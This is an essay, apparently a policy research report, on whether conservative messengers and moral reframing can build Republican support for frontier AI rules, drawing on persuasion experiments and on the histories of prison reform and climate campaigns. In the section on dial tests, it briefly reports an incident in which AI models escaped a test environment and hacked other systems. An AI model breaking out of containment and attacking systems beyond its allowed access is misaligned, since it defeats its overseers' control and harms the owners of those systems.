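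Surprisingly, when climate scientists made the national security appeal, belief that climate change is happening fell, as did support for the renewable energy laws. Participants may have thought that scientists shouldn't be talking about war. Military leaders, by contrast, made people more likely to see climate change as a security threat. A speaker's expertise on the particular point seems to matter, as well as their party.

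Survey participants have to read a message that they could otherwise scroll past, so Matthew Goldberg and colleagues tested real advertisements in a field trial, according to The Journalist's Resource. They chose two competitive congressional districts, one near St. Louis and one near Atlanta, and randomly selected zip codes to receive online videos for a month in the summer of 2019. The speakers included a retired Air Force general, an evangelical Christian academic and Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman. People in the selected areas saw the videos an average of about seven times.

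The researchers surveyed 1,600 people beforehand and a different 1,600 afterwards, of whom 540 were Republicans. In the later survey, 40 percent of Republicans in the areas with the videos said that global warming was real, compared with 33 percent elsewhere. In the same areas, 29 percent of Republicans said that humans cause it, compared with 19 percent elsewhere, and 41 percent said that it will harm future generations, compared with 25 percent elsewhere.

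If about half of the 540 lived in each set of areas, the first result, a gap of 8 points, could be due to chance, but the 16-point gap on future generations is too large for that. Even so, we can't tell how much the messengers contributed, because nobody saw the same videos with Democrats speaking. Belief also rose among Democrats, by 6 to 9 points on two questions, so the information itself may explain part of the effect.

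The trial tested the videos on a favourable audience. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change*, the advertisements went to conservatives who were neither alarmed about climate change nor dismissive of it. More committed sceptics might not have responded. The Journalist's Resource notes that the research doesn't show how long the effects lasted or how well the videos would work in heavily Republican districts. The researchers warn that a change in basic beliefs doesn't always lead to support for a policy.

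### Permission from a fellow member

David Dagan and Steven Teles use the idea of identity vouching in *Prison Break* (2016), their account of conservatives who turned against mass imprisonment. A conservative may already think a rule is sensible but worry that only liberals support it. Support from a conservative with impeccable credentials eases that worry, even if it comes with no new facts about the policy. Someone known for disagreeing with the party is a poor choice to vouch, because other members may not regard that person as one of them.

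Vouching could matter even if it changes nobody's opinion of the rule. Most Republican voters already say they want more AI regulation, but few Republicans in Congress will bring it to a vote. A senator who privately favours safety tests needs some assurance that colleagues, donors and primary voters will tolerate the position, rather than another argument for the tests. The experiments here recruited no members of Congress, so they can test only whether vouching works on ordinary voters.

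The best support for the theory of vouching comes from a study that Bolsen and colleagues cite, in which Phillip Ehret, Leaf Van Boven and David Sherman varied who endorsed a climate ballot proposal. Republicans were more likely to support the proposal when prominent Republicans did. As the theory predicts, the main link between the endorsement and the support was a belief that other Republicans also backed the proposal. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers randomised the endorsement but not the belief. People who liked the proposal may have assumed that other Republicans liked it too.

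Members of a group can also respond by deciding the messenger was never reliable. After Pope Francis called for action on climate change in 2015, Nan Li and colleagues found that conservative Catholics tended to rate him as less credible on the subject. Their study used surveys, so it can't prove that his statement caused the lower ratings. But it shows the risk of relying on one trusted person, since followers may side with their political group when the two disagree.

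Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, used AI chatbots to separate the effect of a speaker's party from that of the speaker's opinion. They asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to choose an issue they cared about and state their view. Each participant then had a short conversation with a chatbot that presented itself as a member of their own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers used participants whose chatbot agreed with them and presented itself as a member of their own party as the comparison group.

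Talking to a dissenting fellow partisan didn't change participants' own positions, but it made them feel slightly less warm towards their party and see a wider gap between their views and those of its members. Someone vouching for AI rules hopes for almost the opposite effect, in which a Republican concludes that the party has room for such rules.

An opponent who agreed with the participant had a larger effect. People felt warmer towards the other party and thought it was closer to them on the issue, though again they kept their own positions. For AI policy, this suggests that a Republican who supports safety tests may do as much to reassure Democrats about Republicans as to persuade other Republicans to support tests. That could help people from both parties work together, even if it doesn't change their positions.

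Most of these effects had vanished when Kim and colleagues surveyed 1,627 of the participants again at least four weeks later. The exception was that people who had talked to the dissenting chatbot still saw a wider gap between themselves and their own party. A chatbot is also a poor substitute for Hawley because it has no career to risk by dissenting and no long reputation as a loyal Republican. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the surprise explanation, and it tests a weak form of vouching.

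### Changing the argument instead of the messenger

The psychologist Matthew Feinberg and the sociologist Robb Willer proposed that environmental campaigns fail with conservatives partly because they rely on liberal values. In *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013), they reported an experiment with about 300 people. One group read about the harm humans do to nature and our duty to protect it. Another read about pollution and contamination, which the researchers expected to appeal to conservatives' concern with purity. A control group read a history of neckties. The purity message raised conservatives' support for environmental protection enough to nearly close the gap with liberals.

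Feinberg and Willer measured attitudes right after people read the messages, and 300 people is a small sample for three messages and two ideologies. Later studies with more people have supported the general idea. In *Moral reframing increases support for economically progressive candidates* (2023), Jan Voelkel, Joseph Mernyk and Willer ran two experiments with 4,138 participants in total, one on a nationally representative sample. An imaginary presidential candidate defended his economic policies by appealing either to equality and social justice or to patriotism, family and tradition. Conservatives and moderates liked him more in the second case. This is a useful replication of the approach, but it measured support for a candidate, who may gain votes without making his policies more popular.

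People seldom choose the arguments most likely to persuade the other side, though these results might suggest that a Democrat could win over conservatives by doing so. In a 2015 paper, Feinberg and Willer asked liberals to persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage. Fewer than one in ten appealed to conservative values, and most used arguments that appealed to liberals. A conservative advocate has an advantage because the arguments that come naturally to conservatives are the ones their audience wants to hear.

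Changing the argument doesn't always help, however. In *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (2016), Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath ran two survey experiments with 1,675 people. They justified climate policy by its benefits for jobs and innovation, communities, or health, instead of using the usual argument about the risks of climate change. None of these justifications reliably increased support.

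This null result is evidence against the idea that any attractive side benefit is enough to persuade people. It is weaker evidence against moral reframing, because better health and more jobs appeal to people of every ideology, not conservatives in particular. By 2016, people had also been hearing arguments about climate change for decades. New arguments about frontier AI might have more effect because fewer people have settled views on it, but so might opponents' arguments.

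A poorly chosen argument can backfire. An earlier study by Teresa Myers and colleagues, which Bolsen and colleagues describe, found that presenting climate change as a national security problem angered people who doubted it. The researchers suspected this was because the argument didn't match the messenger. If so, an advocate who talks about patriotism only when addressing Republicans could do worse than one who never mentions it.

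### When the party's leader disagrees

A conservative advocate of AI rules has to compete with Donald Trump, who has called warnings about AI a hoax. In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested how much a leader's opposition weakens an argument. Their experiment used 48 messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues. The 4,531 participants saw a persuasive message, a cue that Trump or Joe Biden held the opposite position, both, or neither. Each participant answered questions about several issues, giving 22,499 observations.

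Participants moved towards their leader's position, and the leader's cue often had a stronger effect than the argument. But the argument persuaded them about as much with the cue as without it, so the two effects seemed to add together.

Suppose an argument for safety tests raises Republican support by 5 points, and hearing of Trump's opposition lowers it by 8 (these figures are also invented). Republicans who hear both end up 3 points less supportive. A campaigner who looked only at the total would think the argument had failed, but without it support would have fallen by 8 points. Among Republicans who haven't heard Trump's view, the argument gains the full 5 points. The *Trump and AI* poll found that many Republicans still hadn't heard his view in September 2026.

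Tappin and colleagues measured attitudes soon after people read the messages, so their study can't show whether the effect of a leader's cue or of an argument lasts longer. Trump can repeat his position every day, while most voters will hear a detailed argument for AI testing once, if at all. The study also tested arguments rather than advocates, and a leader's cue might affect how people respond to the two differently. For example, Republicans could turn against a Republican who openly defied Trump.

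A policy may also lose support when the opposing party backs it. In experiments on a hypothetical trade agreement, Ma and Miles (2025) told participants where each party stood. Participants favoured the agreement less when their own party opposed it or when the other party supported it. A conservative who campaigns for AI rules beside well-known Democrats may therefore lose some of their advantage in persuading other conservatives. This is one reason allies in both parties sometimes prefer to campaign separately.

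### What the tests on AI have found

The firm Engagious ran the test closest to real campaigning. It uses dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show how they feel while they listen to a message. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of focus groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. Engagious tested conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women separately.

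In the July round, the script told participants to worry about catastrophic AI risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. This fits the surprise explanation if conservatives suspected the executives' motives. Company heads who warn about their own products should normally be highly credible, but JD Vance had already suggested in Paris that big companies might ask for safety rules out of self-interest. A listener who believes this has reason to doubt an executive's warning, just as with the endorsement of the Republican who may have been paid. Conservatives may also have seen the three as technology executives rather than as members of their own group, in which case nobody from their own side was vouching for the message.

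For the August round, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked other systems. The firm reports that the account had a large persuasive effect and horrified many participants. People in both ideological groups now found future risks plausible. An event that people can check may be more convincing than any messenger, especially when they can imagine a motive for the messenger's claims.

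This is suggestive evidence at best. Engagious names no sponsor, gives no sample size and doesn't describe any random assignment. Between rounds, it changed the script as well as the messengers, adding an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replacing a claim that AI makes people "dumber" with one that AI is dehumanising. Either of these script changes could have helped. The firm was also looking for a message that would build support for regulation, so its description of the rival, optimistic script as full of weak arguments deserves some caution.

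Participants in the focus groups supported six policy proposals, including government tests and a duty to report incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so advocates may not need to concentrate on catastrophic risk. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation". A conservative advocate might therefore do better by describing a particular test than by defending AI regulation in general.

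*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports similar results from a message test. Among 1,063 respondents, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least, in every demographic group. However, talking only about children may not serve campaigners for frontier AI rules, because the people they mobilise may want different rules.

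Values may explain part of the response to messages like these. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, January 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that opposes preemption. Respondents saw quotations about AI without the speakers' names. Sixty percent of voters agreed with a statement by Pope Leo XIV that AI's builders need moral discernment and reverence for life. Forty-four percent agreed with Hawley that AI works against "the working man, his liberty and his worth". Only 32 percent agreed with Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation.

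The survey hid the speakers' names, so it measured only the appeal of the words. With his name attached, Hawley's statement might gain support among Republicans and lose some among Democrats, or surprise at hearing it from him might help it with both. The Pope's statement that engineers should be moral is also easier to agree with than Hawley's that a technology is undermining America, so the Pope's lead may have nothing to do with the two men's values. Toscano and Stone could have tested the messengers' effect by showing the names to a random half of the sample.

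One randomised experiment on AI varied the messenger, though not by party. For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), a paper from the IZA institute in Bonn, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta surveyed 2,142 Americans. Some read a message from either a scientist or a journalist saying that AI was good or bad for the environment, while a control group read nothing.

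The content of the message had a large effect. On a scale from -100 to 100, the positive message raised people's view of AI's environmental impact by about 21 points, and the negative one lowered it by 29. The negative message also increased support for environmental regulation of AI companies, but only by 5 points on a scale of the same length. The messenger affected only one of the many outcomes, a preference for refrigerators with AI features.

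Messengers may still matter for AI policy despite this result. Neither a scientist nor a journalist surprises anyone by describing AI's energy use, and neither could vouch for the message on behalf of a party. Because Brodeur and colleagues kept the message the same, we would expect the two to have much the same effect under all three explanations. Their result does show that a campaign would probably waste its time choosing between two respectable, non-partisan messengers.

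Nobody appears to have published a randomised test of partisan messengers on rules for frontier AI. A registered trial with a similar-sounding title, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, was due to run from August to November 2026. Its participants instead reflect on different parts of their identity, such as their economic position, and then divide $100 among four organisations.

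The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could take one proposal, such as mandatory tests before release, and attribute the same argument for it to a Republican, a Democrat or nobody. They could tell some readers that the Republican's group takes money from donors who worry about AI, to see how much suspicion reduces persuasion. If Democrats and independents responded to the Republican as strongly as Republicans did, that would favour surprise over vouching as the explanation. To test the role of values, researchers could attribute both a conservative and a liberal version of the argument to each advocate.

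The main expense would be recruiting enough people. A study needs roughly 770 Republicans in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 7-point difference between two messengers, or about 2,300 in total to test a Republican, a Democrat and no named source. That is more than ten times as many per group as Benegal and Scruggs had. The researchers would also have to question the same people again a month later, because most of the effects Kim and colleagues measured had disappeared by then.

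## What happened when conservatives took up causes associated with liberals?

Experiments measure what a message does within minutes or weeks, but changing a party's position can take decades. American conservatives have campaigned for two causes that most people associated with liberals. Their campaign against mass imprisonment helped change state and federal law, but their campaign for action on climate change produced no law and may have made other conservatives more hostile.

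In 2011 Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House, wrote that the criminal justice system was broken, and none of his rivals for the 2012 presidential nomination used it against him, according to Washington Monthly's *The Conservative War on Prisons* (2012). They did attack him for a 2008 television advertisement in which he sat beside Nancy Pelosi and called for action on climate change. His conservative credentials were the same in both cases, so they can't explain why his rivals responded differently.

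### How conservatives turned against prison

For decades Republicans won elections by promising longer sentences, and Democrats copied them to avoid looking soft on crime. Two of the most influential conservatives to object had been to prison. Charles Colson, an aide to Richard Nixon, served seven months after the Watergate scandal, became a born-again Christian and in 1976 founded Prison Fellowship, an evangelical ministry to prisoners. Pat Nolan had led the Republicans in the California Assembly and supported harsh sentencing laws. After an FBI sting, he pleaded guilty and spent 25 months in federal prison. He then took over the ministry's policy work.

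Dagan and Teles (2015), in *How Conservatives Turned Against Mass Incarceration*, argue that conservatives listened to Colson and Nolan because nobody could mistake them for liberals. Colson held strictly conservative views on abortion and gay rights, and Nolan had known many of the movement's leaders since his youth. Their time in prison also gave them an obvious reason to want prison reform, which made it harder to claim that liberals had co-opted them.

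They began with issues that were politically easy for conservatives. Nolan campaigned for prisoners' religious freedom in the late 1990s, and then for a law against prison rape, which Congress passed unanimously in 2003. Its main Senate backers were the liberal Ted Kennedy and the conservative Jeff Sessions. The Second Chance Act, which President George W. Bush signed in 2008, paid for programmes to help released prisoners return to ordinary life. None of these laws shortened prison sentences, and Sessions later opposed the bills that would have done so.

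Evangelicals responded to the idea of redemption, reasoning that if anyone can be saved, a prison should give people that chance. Anti-tax activists such as Grover Norquist argued from distrust of government. Conservatives had long treated police and prison guards like soldiers, exempt from their usual complaints about bureaucracy, and Norquist wanted to end the exemption. Cost mattered less to him. He called the savings "pennies" compared with those from reforming entitlements, the large federal benefit programmes, but he saw that prisons were one of the few big expenses a state legislator could control.

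Texas provided the model for conservative prison reform. In 2005 the Republican Speaker of the state House told Jerry Madden, his new corrections chairman, not to build more prisons. Madden worked with the Democratic senator John Whitmire on a plan to shorten probation, but Governor Rick Perry vetoed it after prosecutors objected. Two years later, analysts predicted that Texas would be 17,700 prison beds short by 2012, and officials asked for three new prisons. The legislature instead put about $240 million into addiction treatment, short-term lockups and other programmes to prevent reoffending, and this time Perry agreed. By 2012 the prison population had not grown, and Texas had closed a prison for the first time in decades.

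Other states had acted earlier. After the 2001 recession, for example, New York released some prisoners sooner. But Texas had a reputation for being tough on crime that New York lacked. Adam Gelb, who ran criminal justice work at the Pew Charitable Trusts, a large foundation, told Washington Monthly that nobody would suspect a Texas policy of being soft on crime.

The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, started the Right on Crime campaign in 2010 to spread the idea. The campaign's *Statement of Principles* contains little evidence about prisons. Its value came from identity vouching by its more than 90 signatories, including Gingrich, Norquist, Ronald Reagan's attorney general Ed Meese and Tony Perkins of the Family Research Council, a leading evangelical group. Nolan, who collected many of the signatures, said he wanted the position to have "total legitimacy" among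 conservatives.

Kentucky, Pennsylvania, North Carolina, Georgia and Ohio had passed reforms by 2012. Washington Monthly's *How Do You Get Ideologues to Change Their Minds* (2016) adds Oklahoma and South Carolina. The proposals had become more ambitious. The Marshall Project's *How the Right Got Religion on Justice* (2015) lists time off for rehabilitation, fewer returns to jail for technical parole violations, and the removal of some old convictions from records.

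### The First Step Act

Congress took longer to act. In 2016 a bill from the Republican senator Chuck Grassley and the Democrat Dick Durbin to shorten federal drug sentences failed, mainly because the Republican senators Sessions and Tom Cotton opposed it. That July, Frum (2016) interviewed Teles in *The Precarious New Republican Orthodoxy Crime* about whether Donald Trump's rise might end conservative support for reform.

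But Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner, took up the cause in the White House. In 2018 the House passed a bill to improve federal prisons by 360 votes to 59, with only two Republicans voting against it, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justice bill supported by senators* (2018). Most of the opposition came from the left. More than 100 civil rights groups, including the Brennan Center, objected that the bill did not change sentencing (Brennan Center, 2019). In November negotiators added four provisions from the Grassley-Durbin bill, and in December the Senate passed the First Step Act by 87 to 12, with all the opposing votes coming from Republicans.

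The law shortened some mandatory drug sentences and let judges go below the minimum in more cases. It also extended an earlier cut in crack cocaine sentences to about 3,000 people already in prison. Reason's *Senate Passes White House-Backed Criminal Justice Bill by Wide Margin* calls the result modest and full of exceptions that negotiators made to win over law enforcement. Much of law enforcement did support the law, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Senate Passes Landmark Criminal Justice Reform* lists the country's largest police organisation, 172 former federal prosecutors and sheriffs from 34 states among the supporters.

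### Did the advocates cause the change?

Republicans might have changed their minds without Colson and Nolan. Violent crime started falling in the early 1990s, and a decade later few voters called it the country's most important problem. Republicans therefore had fewer votes to lose by abandoning their tough stance on crime. Dagan and Teles think reform would have been impossible without the fall in crime. But most Republicans took more than ten years to respond to it, so it doesn't explain the timing by itself.

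Another common explanation is that state budgets were strained. That may be why other states copied Texas, but it doesn't explain why Texas acted, since Texas had a large surplus in 2007. Reform spread to other states during and after the recession that followed. Dagan and Teles note in *How Unlikely Allies Can Roll Back America's Prison Boom* that the national prison population fell every year from 2009 to 2012, when many states were short of money.

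Cato Unbound's *The Politics of Prison* (2016) discusses a third possibility, that Republicans relaxed because they had won. Once they controlled a state, no Democrat could threaten them by promising to be tougher, and they had to pay for the prisons themselves. An observer in Texas told Dagan and Teles that "all the tough guys are Republicans" and did not want to outdo one another. This explanation fits Texas, Oklahoma and South Carolina, but it fits less well in Pennsylvania, Ohio and North Carolina, which were much less safe for the party.

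The best evidence for the advocates' influence comes from people who say they were influenced. Gingrich said Colson and Nolan were "absolutely central" to his change of mind. Tim Dunn, a Texas oilman, paid for the think tank's first criminal justice post after hearing Colson on the radio. Such accounts may exaggerate how much personal persuasion mattered, but Dunn's funding is harder to dismiss. The advocates probably used a favourable situation to give Republicans a programme they could adopt quickly.

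### What survived when crime rose

The number of murders rose by nearly 30 percent in 2020, and many Republicans again promised to be tough on crime. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, called the First Step Act a "jailbreak bill" in 2023 and said he would repeal it if he became president. In 2024 Louisiana, whose Republican legislature had passed major reforms seven years earlier, abolished parole for almost everyone who committed a crime from that August on.

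Reformers adapted their argument when voters became worried about crime again, because appeals to saving money and redeeming prisoners had become less useful. Smith (2024), a former White House official who had worked on the First Step Act, told a Senate committee that the country was "at a crossroads". He had helped form a new coalition with law enforcement groups, based on conservative principles for reducing crime.

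The organisations mostly stayed together. In June 2025, 14 groups, including the Conservative Political Action Conference and the American Civil Liberties Union, endorsed a shared set of principles (Durso, 2025). The Princeton School of Public and International Affairs (2025) summarises the values behind them as safety, fairness, dignity and accountability. Nobody campaigns against those values, so endorsing them shows less commitment than voting to shorten prison sentences would.

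The laws lasted longer than the rhetoric. The First Step Act was still in force when Trump returned to office in 2025. The number of people in state and federal prisons fell from about 1.6 million in 2009 to 1.2 million in 2021, partly because courts closed and some prisons released people early during the pandemic. By 2023 it had risen only to 1.25 million.

### Conservatives for climate action

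Evangelical Christians seemed to offer a way to overcome Republican resistance to climate laws. One scholar, McCammack, thought they might be "America's greatest hope" for legislation. In February 2006 the Evangelical Environmental Network launched the Evangelical Climate Initiative with money from two foundations that support environmental work. The signatories of its call for action included the heads of Christian universities and Rick Warren, one of the country's best-known pastors.

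Opponents had already begun to organise. In January a conservative religious group wrote to the National Association of Evangelicals, asking it not to take a position on global warming. *Spreading the Gospel of Climate Change* (Bean and Teles, 2015) reports that Richard Cizik, the association's chief lobbyist and the campaign's most visible champion, withdrew his own signature. James Dobson, whose radio show reached millions of evangelicals, attacked Cizik on air, and in 2007 Dobson and Perkins asked the association's board to censure him, but the board refused. Cizik resigned in December 2008 after saying he was open to civil unions for same-sex couples, so climate was not the immediate cause.

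Perkins vouched for prison reform but tried to discipline a fellow evangelical over climate change. Colson did much the same. In 2000 he signed a declaration calling free markets the best way to care for the earth, and he complained when journalists publicised evangelicals' divisions over the climate.

Barrett Duke, who directed policy for the political arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, told Bean and Teles that he had been willing to consider the case for climate action in 2004. But economic conservatives, who he recalled were more worried than religious conservatives, told him that Cizik was harming the movement. He also came to doubt the science and thought the proposed remedies would eliminate millions of jobs.

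The evangelicals who signed the climate statement didn't fight back against its opponents. Bean and Teles distinguish convening power, the ability to gather prominent people behind a statement, from mobilised power, a base of supporters who want a policy badly enough to defend it. The climate campaign had only convening power. Andy Crouch, a signatory and an editor at a leading evangelical magazine, described himself as "part of the shimmering penumbra of signatures". At the Florida megachurch of another prominent signatory, even the pastor in charge of environmental work avoided mentioning climate change in case it put people off. Prison reformers, by contrast, could rely on thousands of evangelicals who had met prisoners through ministry.

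Gingrich's advertisement with Pelosi was part of a campaign by a group Al Gore founded. A year after it appeared, Gingrich testified against the Democrats' climate bill, and in 2011 he called the advertisement the dumbest thing he had done in years. The televangelist Pat Robertson also appeared in a climate advertisement in April 2008, but by 2012 he was denying that global warming was real.

The House passed the climate bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, so it would have failed without its eight Republican supporters. Seven of the eight came from the most liberal part of their party, where evangelical leaders had the least influence, so their votes are weak evidence that cross-party persuasion worked. In the Senate, the Republican Lindsey Graham worked on a similar bill with the Democrat John Kerry, then announced in the summer of 2010 that he no longer found the science convincing.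 Bean and Teles suspect that his party pressured him but have no direct evidence. The Senate abandoned the bill in July.

In 2009 Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, introduced a more conservative climate bill that would have taxed carbon and cut payroll taxes in return. The following June he lost the Republican primary runoff by about 71 percent to 29. He has attributed the loss to his views on climate change, though he had also supported the 2008 bank bailout and opposed sending more troops to Iraq. The size of the defeat may have mattered more to other Republicans than its exact cause.

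In 2017 three Republicans, former secretaries of state James Baker and George Shultz and former Treasury secretary Henry Paulson, proposed a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Their plan would have returned all the money to households and repealed many existing regulations. ExxonMobil and other oil companies endorsed it, but in 2018 the House voted 229 to 180 to condemn carbon taxes, with only six Republicans voting against the resolution.

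These campaigns kept a conservative case for climate action alive, and Inglis's later videos had some success with Republican voters. The campaigns may also have done harm. The share of conservatives who believed global warming was under way fell from about half before the debate over the bill to 30 percent by 2010. But the recession and the reaction against President Obama could explain much of the drop, so it's hard to blame the advocates.

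In 2022 Democrats passed a major climate law without any Republican votes. Three years later Republicans cut many of its subsidies in the budget bill that had included the ban on state AI laws until the Senate removed it. The First Step Act survived a change of party in the White House, perhaps because both parties had voted for it, though it also cost much less than the climate law.

### What the comparison predicts for AI

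Two cases are too few to establish a rule. Prison reform and climate policy differ in at least five ways that could each explain the result, and the cases don't show which of them did. Teles also co-wrote the main study of each campaign, so the studies are not independent. The comparison is more useful as a source of predictions about AI.

| | Prison reform | Climate action | Prediction for AI rules |
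|---|---|---|---|
| Organised opposition | Prosecutors and police, whom negotiators could partly satisfy | Coal, oil and wider business groups | Opposition grows as a binding law gets closer |
| Cost to Republican donors | Low, and some donors paid for the campaign | High | Donors resist limits on frontier models most |
| Advocates' positions | Former officials vouched and serving ones passed laws | Serving advocates reversed or lost, and retired ones had no votes | Outside advocates achieve little without serving Republicans |
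| Fit with conservative principles | Less government | New taxes or regulation | Defending state laws is easier than creating a federal licence |
| The other party's leaders | Liberal funders stayed quiet | Pelosi, Gore and Kerry were prominent | Joint campaigns cost conservatives some credibility |

The donors Charles and David Koch also took different sides in the two cases, so they evidently didn't object to every cause that liberals liked. They pressed the Senate to pass the First Step Act, but the president of the Evangelical Environmental Network says they were among the funders who helped push his allies to retreat on climate. Donors to the Leading the Future network have billions of dollars at stake in AI and support candidates in both parties, so strict AI rules resemble climate policy more than prison reform.

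The AI industry is more divided than the prosecutors or the oil companies seemed to be, since Anthropic's Dario Amodei has asked for slower progress. This division may help regulation less than it appears to, because climate efforts failed even with corporate support. Ten large corporations helped environmental groups plan climate legislation, and oil companies endorsed the elder statesmen's tax. Opponents may also be slow to organise. The religious network against climate action did little between 2000 and 2005, until evangelicals began discussing the subject seriously. Early agreement on AI could likewise mean only that nobody feels threatened yet.

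Former officials can endorse a position without fearing a primary challenge, and almost all the politicians on Right on Crime's list are former officials. But prison reform also had supporters in office. Besides Madden and Grassley, these included John Cornyn, then the second-ranking Republican in the Senate. The Texas Tribune's *Cornyn's push for federal prison reform helps First Step Act* (2018) describes his long campaign. Baker and Shultz had no comparable supporter. For AI, a senator like Josh Hawley may matter more than a famous adviser outside government, if Republicans like him keep winning primaries.

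Dagan and Teles doubt that their account applies to causes that need more regulation, taxes or spending. They recommend the approach for issues that advocates can present as limits on the state, such as surveillance. Their doubt is a serious warning for frontier AI rules, which put new duties on private companies. Clever design may do little to help, since most Republicans still saw the carbon tax plan as a tax even though it returned the money and cut regulation.

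But some AI proposals fit conservative principles better than others. A Republican who opposes federal preemption is defending the powers of the states, and one who supports tests for biological or cyber weapons can treat the tests as national defence. From the two cases, we would expect conservatives to have more success blocking a federal ban on state laws than creating a licensing agency.

Liberals quietly did a great deal for prison reform. The Open Society Institute, which George Soros funds, managed a coalition that never acted under its own name. Pew hired a conservative pollster to test messages, and the liberal Public Welfare Foundation gave money to both Prison Fellowship and the Texas think tank. Dagan wrote in New America's *How Conservatives Turned Against Mass Incarceration* (2015) that activists kept this cooperation discreet "to avoid tainting the credibility of the activists".

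Keeping support quiet is also risky, because opponents can present it as a plot. The American Spectator's *Report Concedes Failure in Green Smuggling Effort to Co-opt Evangelicals* presented the climate campaign this way. The Capital Research Center, a conservative group, introduces the founder of the council behind the elder statesmen's tax as an environmental activist.

It is also unclear how much the Democrats' low profile helped. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *Senate Passes Criminal Justice Reform Bill*, Grassley urged Republicans to show that their president could do what Obama couldn't. The sentencing reforms had failed under Obama and passed under Trump. But Sessions, the reforms' leading opponent, had left the Senate to become attorney general, and he lost that job in November 2018, the month negotiators reached their compromise. Trump had also pressed the Senate's Republican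 leader to hold the vote.

Public attention may work differently for AI than it did for prisons. Prison reformers needed voters to stop worrying about crime, because worried voters wanted longer sentences. Most Republican voters already think the government has done too little to regulate AI. A Republican who supports new rules could therefore gain from more attention to AI, as long as that attention doesn't make the rules look more Democratic.

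## Who makes the conservative case for frontier AI rules, and what do critics say of the strategy?

The conservative campaign for AI rules has many outside supporters but few Republicans in office, whereas prison reform needed both respected outsiders to vouch for it and Republican officeholders to pass it. The best-known outsider is Steve Bannon, who worked in the White House during Trump's first term and now hosts the *War Room* podcast. NDTV quotes him as calling AI "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind". Josh Hawley is the most prominent senator on the same side, and The American Conservative also counts two Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah, among the party's AI sceptics.

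These people don't all want the same rules. Bannon wants the government to approve powerful models before release, while many other sceptics care more about children's access to chatbots or data center construction. The groups around them also differ in how closely they work with the left.

### The groups behind the campaign

Amy Kremer's Humans First began as a cross-party project. In March 2026 it gathered dozens of New Yorkers in a church hall to oppose the technology companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. One organiser, Jeremy Ornstein, came from the Sunrise Movement, a climate group that opposed Trump. Joe Allen, a Bannon associate, represented Trump's supporters. Kremer ran outreach to conservatives, and Alexander McCoy, who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris, ran outreach to the left, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives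 unite to push back on big AI*.

A month later the group abandoned this arrangement and relaunched as an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" with Kremer as chair. It announced that its progressive staff would form a separate group. Kremer's standing with Trump's supporters is hard to question. She was a Tea Party leader and helped organise the rally that preceded the Capitol riot of January 2021, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*. In October 2026 Humans First published an "America First AI Policy", which Gold (2026) first reported in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*.

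Brendan Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI works with both sides. He signed a letter to Trump with Kremer and Bannon in May 2026. In September his organisation joined Public Citizen, Common Cause and other progressive groups in a letter to Senate leaders, which Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), published. The groups asked for binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that leaves states free to go further. The Institute for Family Studies, the conservative group that opposes preemption, also signed.

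In 2025, about a dozen evangelical leaders, including Johnnie Moore of the Congress of Christian Leaders and Samuel Rodriguez of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, asked Trump to set up an advisory council on AI, according to The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council*. They wanted to see "the AI revolution accelerating responsibly", as Fox News quoted them.

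Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, supplies much of the money. Former Representatives Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, and Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, founded its network to counter the industry's election spending, according to a report on the Institute for Family Studies website. In July 2026 the group announced a $15 million project to build conservative support for safeguards. The Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* says the project opened with more than $7 million of advertising featuring Hawley, Senators Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody, and Representative Byron Donalds. Cotton, who helped defeat the 2016 sentencing bill, is not known for taking up liberal causes.

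Stewart also chairs the AI team at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump (*AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team*, 2025). The institute has a three-year, $10 million AI programme, which it calls the conservative movement's largest investment in the subject (America First Policy Institute, 2025). However, it also wants America to lead in AI and is not simply a campaigner for strict rules. One of the AI team's first fellows was Dean Ball, who now works for OpenAI and whom The American Conservative calls probably the most eloquent spokesman for the techno-optimists.

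The Alliance for a Better Future, which The American Conservative calls socially conservative, appears to be sceptical of the AI industry. Its adviser Brad Littlejohn has compared unconstrained AI development to a runaway train. This classification is tentative because it relies on an adviser's remarks rather than a policy platform or a list of donors. Littlejohn has also complained of harm to children, workers and communities, but those complaints don't show whether the group wants rules for frontier models in particular.

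### The letter of May 2026

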